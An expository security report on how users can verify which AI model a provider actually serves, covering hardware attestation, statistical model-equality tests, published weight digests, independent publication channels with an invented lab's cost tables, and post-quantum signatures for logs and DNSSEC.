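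Tinfoil, a company that runs open-weight models, pins the weights in Sigstore's public log and compares them with what is running in its enclave, the protected part of the server. Open weights give users an extra check that Apple's and Meta's designs may not allow. If someone stole Tinfoil's release credentials and logged altered weights, the log and the enclave would still match, but anyone could detect the change by comparing the logged weights with the original publisher's.

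According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a Microsoft Azure service has a public attestation policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the system prompt and the software that runs them.

| Service | What the public record covers | Who keeps the record |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's PCC | All code, and possibly model weights | Apparently Apple |
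| WhatsApp's Private Processing | Programs, model weights and probably prompts | Cloudflare |
| Tinfoil | Open model weights | Sigstore |
| Azure Confidential AI Inferencing | Approved versions of the model, system prompt and runtime | Microsoft publishes the policy |

### Testing a service without attestation

Most people who use the leading models can't make any of these checks. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, found in September that Google and Amazon sell suitable hardware but don't offer attestation through their main model APIs, and that Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such service. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable* cites Anthropic's published design for confidential inference, but customers can't use a design to check a server. *Beyond Training* estimates that providers could meet a regulator's attestation requirement within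 two to three years, because much of the hardware already exists.

Until then, customers can only study the answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well this detects a provider secretly using a quantized copy, which costs less to run. They made two quantized copies of each of four open models, which had 7 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). They then trained programs to tell an original from a copy, using 10,000 answers from each version for training and another 1,000 from each for testing. The programs were right between 48.7% and 51.65% of the time, no better than chance.

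The same method is much more accurate when the models differ more. In earlier work, it was right about 98% of the time for unrelated models and about 80% of the time for different-sized models from the same family. This may explain why the tests of unofficial resellers described above found so many mismatches, since those tests checked for a different model sold under the advertised name.

Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues asked each model about its identity 500 times. The answers usually named the correct family and developer, but gave correct details of size or quantization less than 5% of the time. A provider can also use a system prompt to tell the model to claim another identity.

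A statistical test called model equality testing compares a set of answers from the service with a set from a trusted copy of the model. For two answers x and y, let k(x, y) be the number of positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). The test then computes

D = average k within the first set + average k within the second set − 2 × average k between the sets

If the same model produced both sets, D should be close to zero. Shuffling the answers between the sets, as in Kröger and Barkett's test of Grok, shows how large D can get by chance.

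Cai and colleagues ran 100 simulated audits of each case, with 1,000 shuffles per audit and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The prompts were 25 excerpts from Wikipedia in several languages, and each answer was at most 50 tokens long. For the smaller models, the test detected a quantized copy in fewer than 20% of audits, and usually in about 5%, which is what false alarms alone would produce. It did better on two 70-billion-parameter models when every answer came from the quantized copy, but when only a fifth of the answers came from that copy, the detection rate fell to about 5%.

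If a provider substitutes a fifth of its answers at random, an auditor who sends 25 requests has a 99.6% chance (1 − 0.8^25) of receiving at least one substituted answer, but can't use the test to distinguish it from the rest. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

False alarms are also a problem. Cai and colleagues sometimes found large differences between two services running the same model, even when a reputable provider ran one of them, apparently because the services used different software.

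Auditors can also compare the probability a model assigned to each token, which some services report. Cai and colleagues conclude that this offers stronger guarantees than comparing text. But in March 2025, four of the eleven providers they surveyed, including Anthropic, didn't report these probabilities. A provider that wanted to avoid an audit could stop reporting them or, for questions it recognised, copy them from the genuine model.

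### Publishing a digest now and the weights later

A company that keeps its weights secret could let outsiders check its past claims by publishing a digest of the weights now and releasing the weights later. One proposal would make the digest part of the model's name, so the toy model from earlier might be called toy-1.0-3e23e816. If the company changed the weights without changing the name, outsiders could detect the mismatch once the weights were released.

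The company would also run the model deterministically, so the same input would always give the same output. After the weights were released, a customer could run them on the input from an old conversation and check whether the answer matched. This would link the digest to what the server had run, and it would require no special hardware, though the check could only happen after a long delay. The customer would need the full system prompt and settings, and the company would have to sign each answer when it was given, or customers could invent conversations to embarrass it. Small differences between chips can also change a model's output, so the published record would have to specify the hardware and software.

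Under the proposal, a company would similarly run safety tests in attested hardware before releasing a model, and permanently record the complete transcripts and digests of the inputs. Once the weights were published, outsiders could confirm that the company had tested the model it sold and hadn't left out unfavorable results.

Secret weights don't need the random value that protects a secret prompt, because they have far too many possible values for anyone to guess. If the company were secretly reselling an open model, people could detect it because the model's digest would match that of the public files. But changing a single number in the weights would prevent the match.

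An independent party would hold a copy of the weights until the release, in case the company loses them or refuses to publish. The holder should compute the digest on the day the copy arrives, because if it waits until the release date, it may find that it has spent years storing the wrong file. Storing even a very large model is cheap, but the holder would become an attractive target for thieves.

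The hardest part may be deciding when to publish. Under the proposal, the company would wait until public models are already more capable in every risk area it tracks, so that the release adds little danger. Somebody has to judge when that has happened, and the company has an obvious interest in delaying. It would be better to name the judge when the digest is published and set a deadline for the judge's public decision.

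A company could use zero-knowledge proofs to show mathematically, without revealing the weights, that the committed model produced a particular answer. Cai and colleagues point out that these proofs still require a lot of extra computation for large models. For now, a company could perhaps produce proofs for a few disputed answers, but not for every answer it sells.

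## When two publication channels are independent

Two publication channels are independent if being able to change one doesn't help an attacker change the other. A publisher can offer several records that fail this test because they all depend on the same company or password. For example, NVIDIA's users can get both a model and the certificate for checking it from NGC, and an ANS client may rely on GoDaddy at every step. Few pairs of channels are completely independent, so it is more useful to ask how much an attacker would have to spend to change every channel that a user checks.

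### Finding the shared credentials

A publisher can start with five questions about each channel:

- Who can write to it?
- Who can reset that access, for example after someone forgets a password?
- Which company hosts it?
- Which key protects it, and which algorithm does the key use?
- Where did the user's software get its trust anchor?

The question about resets probably exposes the most problems. A publisher may use different passwords for a hub, a code site and a DNS provider, but if all three send reset links to one inbox, anyone who can read that inbox can change all three passwords. One company can also host several records. Cloudflare sells domain registration and DNS hosting, runs a popular resolver and holds the log for WhatsApp's Private Processing, so a publisher could easily end up with three records on one host.

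The trust anchor, here the domain and key that users check against, is easy to overlook. If users learn them from the model's page on the hub, an intruder who can edit that page can point users to their own domain and key, and every check will agree with the altered model. Josefsson (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, complains that the rivals of PGP, an older system for signing files and email, have "given up on solving" the problem of getting public keys to users.

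The publisher next lists each credential and what an attacker could change with it. "Credential" has a broad meaning here, and includes a bribed employee or a way of breaking an algorithm. Let S be any set of credentials that together let an attacker change every channel the user checks. Then

cost of undetected tampering = the lowest total cost of any such set S

A dozen credentials have only 4,096 combinations, which a short program can try in an instant. The costs will be rough guesses, but it is useful to know which credentials are in the cheapest set even if the guesses are wrong. If the set contains only one credential, the publisher has a problem whatever that credential costs.

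### An invented laboratory with four channels

Cedar, an invented laboratory, releases the toy model and posts the model's digest on a hub, on GitHub, in a DNS record and in a transparency log. Employees reach all four through one company login, and an administrator of that login can reset any of the four. The costs below are also invented.

Suppose an attacker can take over the administrator's login for $20,000. The attacker replaces the digest on the hub, on GitHub and in the DNS, then signs a new log entry in Cedar's name. The old entry is still in the log, but the user's software finds a valid entry for the altered model, and all four records match.

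Cedar first takes the DNS account out of the company login and gives it a separate password, which would cost $15,000 to steal. This makes an attack cheaper. The attacker previously had to steal the company login for $20,000, but the DNS password is enough to change everything. Whoever controls Cedar's DNS can redirect its email, request a password reset for the administrator and receive the link, so the attacker doesn't need to spend $35,000 to steal both passwords.

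Cedar fixes this by turning off email resets, so anyone who loses access has to appear in person. It also stops signing log entries through the company login and instead signs them with a key kept in a safe that two employees have to open together. Finally, it asks a university to download each release, compute the digest and post it from the university's GitHub account instead of Cedar's.

| Arrangement | What the attacker needs | Cost |
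|---|---|---|
| One login resets everything | Company login | $20,000 |
| DNS has its own password | DNS password | $15,000 |
| No resets by email | Company login and DNS password | $35,000 |
| Log key in a safe | Both of those and the log key ($60,000) | $95,000 |
| University posts the GitHub copy | All of those and the university's account ($30,000) | $125,000 |

A single release script that automatically posts the digest to Cedar's channels could undo most of this separation, because the script needs access to every channel and an attacker who takes it over gets that access too. The separation also doesn't detect tampering before release, since Cedar and the university would compute the same digest from the same altered files.

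The $125,000 figure applies only to users who already know Cedar's domain, the log key and the university's account name. For a new user who follows links from the hub page, the figure is $20,000, because an attacker with the company login can change those links. Cedar could include all three details in its research papers and in the download software, though the software would then need protection too.

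Cedar can test its list by rehearsing an attack. It makes a harmless release, gives a trusted tester the administrator's login and counts how many of the four records the tester can change in a day. This might reveal a forgotten connection, such as two accounts that share a recovery phone number. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, since a real attacker may have more than a day.

### Accepting a digest when k of n channels agree

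If users require all four channels to match, one expired domain can stop everyone from loading the model. Under a looser rule, users accept a digest when at least k of the n channels agree on it. An attacker then has to forge k channels to get a false digest accepted. To block the genuine digest, the attacker has to change or disable n − k + 1 channels, so that fewer than k still show it. With four channels and a requirement of three, an attacker would have to forge three channels to get a false digest accepted, but only change or disable two to block the genuine one.

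The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so a rule that makes forgery harder makes blocking easier. For Cedar's final arrangement, the costs are:

| Channels that must agree | Channels to forge | Cheapest forgery | Channels to block | Cheapest block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $15,000 | 4 | $125,000 |
| 2 | 2 | $35,000 | 3 | $65,000 |
| 3 | 3 | $65,000 | 2 | $35,000 |
| 4 | 4 | $125,000 | 1 | $15,000 |

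As with witnesses, a digest should pass only if more than half of the channels carry it. Otherwise, with four channels, two could carry the genuine digest and two the false one, and both digests would pass.

Requiring three channels instead of four cuts the cost of forgery almost in half, because the attacker no longer needs the log key in the safe. Cedar can do better by requiring the log and any two of the other three channels. Forgery then costs $95,000, while the cheapest way to block the genuine digest still costs $35,000. But users can't load a new release while the log is down.

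Apple has a rule of this kind for some components in Google's data centres. It requires two roots of trust from different vendors, and both have to agree.

Blocking may be much easier than these figures suggest. An attacker who controls a user's network can cut off several channels at once without stealing anything. When channels are blocked, the software should refuse to load a new model. It should never count only the channels that respond. If the rule required agreement from three quarters of the channels that answer, an attacker could block three of four channels, forge the fourth and get perfect agreement.

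### What a shared cause does to the odds

Even a small overlap between channels greatly increases the chance that they all fail together. Suppose each of three channels has a 1% chance of compromise in a given year. If the channels are independent, the chance that an attacker compromises all three is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of compromises come from a cause that hits all three, such as a shared company login. The shared cause has a 0.1% chance of occurring, and each channel keeps a 0.9% chance of failing separately. The total is about

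0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

or one in a thousand. Each channel is as safe as it was before, yet complete failure is a thousand times more likely, and nearly all of the risk comes from the shared cause.

A fourth channel behind the same login would barely change this figure, but one outside that login, with its own 1% risk, would lower it to about one in 100,000. A small publisher may therefore gain more from one record at another organisation than from several more records of its own.

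Programs written by separate teams don't necessarily fail independently, though software engineers once hoped they would. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a voter compares the outputs and accepts the majority's answer. The method's promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) by running 27 versions, written at two universities, on a million test cases. Each version was very reliable alone, but several failed on the same case far more often than independence would predict.

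Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about the work. Two versions can still be safer than one, but the experiment's result means that multiplying their failure rates doesn't reliably estimate how often both will fail.

The same caution applies to publication channels, probably more strongly, because Knight and Leveson's programs failed by accident, while an attacker looks for a weakness that all the channels share.

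More data won't easily settle whether two channels are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the claimed failure rate is extremely low. By a standard rule of thumb, if N trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. To support a claim of one joint compromise in a million years, a publisher would need about three million combined years of records from comparable publishers, with no joint compromises.

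A recent flaw in Sigstore shows how separate programs can fail together. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes how a thief with one stolen login token could have signed files in the publisher's name indefinitely. The flaw involved Ed25519, a common signature method. To check a signature made of two parts, R and s, the software tests whether

s·B = R + h·A

where B is a fixed point on a curve, A is the signer's public key and h is a digest that depends on the message. Sigstore wrongly accepted the curve's identity point, which behaves like zero, as a public key. The term h·A then vanishes whatever the message, so one fixed signature fits every file.

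The thief could keep using a certificate that should have become useless after ten minutes. Sigstore's timestamp covers the signature, which never changed, so a timestamp from those ten minutes also worked for files the thief chose later. Chainguard reported the problem on 22 November 2026, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for the Go, Rust and Python versions the same day. A user who had checked a model with two of those versions might have got the same wrong result from both.

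### Shared cryptography and the December 2026 statement

Channels with separate passwords and hosts can still depend on the same cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the findings were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards from the US agency NIST, which cover newer methods designed to resist attack by quantum computers.

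The NSA and two other US agencies had referred to the discoveries in a joint statement on 2 December. They wrote that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. That is a slightly weaker assurance, since it doesn't rule out an immediate threat to a few targets.

The companies didn't specify in these announcements whether the weaknesses concern signatures, so outsiders can't tell which signatures on AI models are affected, if any. A publisher who switches algorithms on a hunch could replace a sound one with a weaker one.

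The announcement gives publishers a good reason to fill in the algorithm column of their lists. Suppose Cedar's DNS records and log entries both rely on ECDSA P-256, a signature method that DNSSEC and Sigstore commonly use. Someone who could forge those signatures might defeat both records without opening the safe or stealing the DNS password, so "a way to forge ECDSA signatures" belongs on Cedar's list of credentials. The cost of obtaining one is unknown, but AI has probably made such discoveries cheaper.

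A digest that a user saved earlier is less exposed, because comparing two digests requires no signature. Transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum* explains that a quantum computer would reduce the strength of a 256-bit digest to the equivalent of 128 bits, which is still impractical to attack. That argument applies to quantum computers, not to whatever Anthropic and OpenAI found.

The two companies published their statement in two channels, one on each company's website. An intruder at one company could have altered its copy, but readers could have compared that copy with the other one. The copies name the companies in opposite orders, so their digests differ even where the meaning is identical. Publishers who want software to compare copies have to agree on the exact text first.

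If every channel moved to the same new algorithm, the channels would still share a cause of failure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack did not affect any system in production, but it supports the view in Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) that the ability to change algorithms is a better measure of readiness than faith in any one of them.

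Publishers can also require two signature algorithms. *Two Signatures, One Certificate* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) describes a new internet specification for certificates that combine ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature method, with an older one such as RSA or ECDSA. A forger has to break both, which protects against an unexpected mathematical discovery that breaks one of them, but not against a thief who finds both private keys on the same computer.

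### Post-quantum plans for signatures, logs and DNSSEC

On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems by the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner. Neither company mentioned signatures on published models or prompts.

Model signing will probably follow Sigstore's timetable for post-quantum signatures, since OMS relies heavily on Sigstore's tools. Sigstore (2025) planned to let people sign with their own post-quantum keys as soon as possible and to convert its public services once reliable software was available. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes progress on the first part. Users of some Sigstore commands can now choose from a list of approved algorithms. Trail of Bits also wrote working versions of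 ML-DSA and another post-quantum method to test the design, but that doesn't mean the public service supports them.

Signature size is one reason for the slow pace. OpenSSF Community Day's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026) compares an ECDSA signature of about 70 bytes with a 3,309-byte signature from a common version of ML-DSA. A few extra kilobytes hardly matter for a 30-gigabyte model, but they add up in a log with hundreds of millions of entries.

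Sigstore's developers could protect the log first. Hayden-IO's *Dual-sign checkpoint with PQC signing algorithm* proposes that Rekor sign each checkpoint with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA. An attacker who worked out a publisher's private key would still have to enter each forged signature in the log, where the publisher could find it. This would give the developers time to protect the rest of the system, provided users' software requires a log entry and the publisher checks the log.

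A later design depends on the log even more. In *Simplicity through Transparency*, Blauzvern plans to reduce what the user needs for verification to a signed checkpoint, and expects this to preserve Sigstore's security. A Sigstore signature and its log entry already count as one channel against a thief who has stolen the publisher's login, because both come from that login. Under the new design, both would also depend on the same checkpoint, which gives publishers another reason to count them as one channel. Signatures from outside witnesses would then be a natural second channel.

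Josefsson doesn't see Sigstore's central log as a major problem, because monitors and witnesses can check it. That is a fair defence of the design, but users' software doesn't yet require witness signatures.

Witnesses need new algorithms as well, since anyone who could forge their signatures could create a split view. Transparency.dev reports that the TrustFabric team has added ML-DSA to its software for running logs, and that its staging witnesses already sign with it. The team is working towards Google's 2029 deadline.

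DNSSEC will probably take longest to move to post-quantum signatures. In September 2026, Neuteboom and Westerbaan announced in *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC* that Cloudflare's public resolver could check ML-DSA signatures. Each signature is 2,420 bytes, but many DNS servers limit UDP replies to 1,232 bytes, so the resolver has to repeat the query over TCP.

The old signatures create a more serious problem. Domains will have to publish both old and new signatures for years, because older resolvers understand only the old ones. Under the usual DNSSEC rule, a resolver accepts any single valid chain of signatures, so adding a stronger signature gives no protection against someone who can forge the weaker one. Cloudflare's resolver instead requires the new signature if the parent domain's records show that there should be one.

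Even this works only if every level above the domain, up to the DNS root, has also switched. Neuteboom and Westerbaan describe the danger at the root as "break once, forge everywhere". CircleID's *Preparing DNSSEC for the Post Quantum Era* notes that the last change of the root's main key took years of planning. Until the root switches, a publisher who wants a post-quantum record of a digest should use a channel outside the DNS.

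### Separate staff, delays and lost keys

Four separate passwords offer little protection if one engineer knows them all, because an attacker then has to bribe or threaten only that engineer. Cedar should have different people manage the DNS and the log, and neither should be able to reset the other's access. A three-person research group can't divide the work this way, so asking a university to keep a record may be more practical than inventing new roles. An outside record also helps when the head of the laboratory, whom every employee has to obey, orders the tampering.

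If users wait before accepting a new version, an attacker has to keep the forgery in place for longer. Suppose Cedar's users wait three days and check the channels at the start and end of the wait. If Cedar has a 50% chance each day of noticing a false record, the forgery has a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of going unnoticed for all three days. The second check also defeats a thief who changes a DNS record for an hour and then restores it. If nobody at Cedar checks the records, the forgery always survives and the delay only holds up honest releases.

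Urgent security fixes need a way to skip the wait, and attackers will try to use it. Cedar could normally require three channels to agree, and let a release skip the wait only when all four do. A change of signing key should have a much longer wait than an ordinary release, perhaps 30 days, because whoever controls the new key can approve everything that follows.

Any method of recovering a lost credential can also be used to steal it. The key in Cedar's safe provides $60,000 of protection only if an attacker has no cheaper way to replace it. If users will accept a new key because of an email from Cedar's support desk, the attacker will target the support desk instead of the safe. But without a recovery method, a fire that destroyed the key could end the channel permanently.

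Sharing authority among several keys makes losing a key less serious. The Update Framework does this with its offline keys, which Nesbitt notes people use only about once a year. Sigstore had five keyholders for its root of trust in 2021. If approval requires three of five keys, for example, a thief needs three and the publisher can lose two. After a loss, the remaining holders should approve a replacement promptly, because further losses could leave them unable to approve anything.

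### False alarms and checks nobody runs

More channels also mean more chances for an honest mistake. Suppose each of four channels has a 2% chance of showing the wrong digest after a release because someone forgot to update it. If users require all four to agree, about 7.8% of releases will cause a false alarm. If they require only three, about 0.23% will. This calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent, but a faulty release script could easily cause mistakes on several channels at once.

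A publisher can also lose a channel through somebody else's mistake. On 5 May 2026, the operator of Germany's .de domain published broken DNSSEC signatures, which made millions of domains unreachable. Cloudflare put temporary measures in place during the outage. Cloudflare Radar's *DNS query volume from AS60425* links to accounts of that failure and of a similar one in Albania's .al domain, where Cloudflare got websites working again by having its resolver skip the DNSSEC check.

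Skipping validation was sensible for people trying to read a website, but it would be dangerous for software that looks up a model's digest, because a forged record can pass as genuine while the check is off. Cloudflare's resolver returned a code showing that it had skipped validation for .al, and a model downloader should treat such an answer as missing.

Hardly anyone makes the checks, which is an even larger problem. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) reports, from Cloudflare's data, that DNSSEC protected only 0.57% of DNS queries from end to end. The share of queries that requested DNSSEC had fallen from about 12% to 10% during the year. Nesbitt reports being asked four or five times in a month what a signature adds, and concedes that on a day when nothing has gone wrong, it adds little that anyone can see.

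A few careful users can still help the rest if an attack reaches many people. If 1% of users check and 1,000 people download an altered model, the chance that at least one of them checks is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

That person has to report the mismatch, and by then hundreds of others may have run the model. For an attack on a single ministry, the chance is back to 1%.

Most publishers will get more protection from two channels that the download software checks every time than from six that users are asked to compare by hand. Cedar's best pair would be the log and the university's copy. Neither depends on the company login, and forging both would cost $90,000, compared with $20,000 for all four of Cedar's original records.
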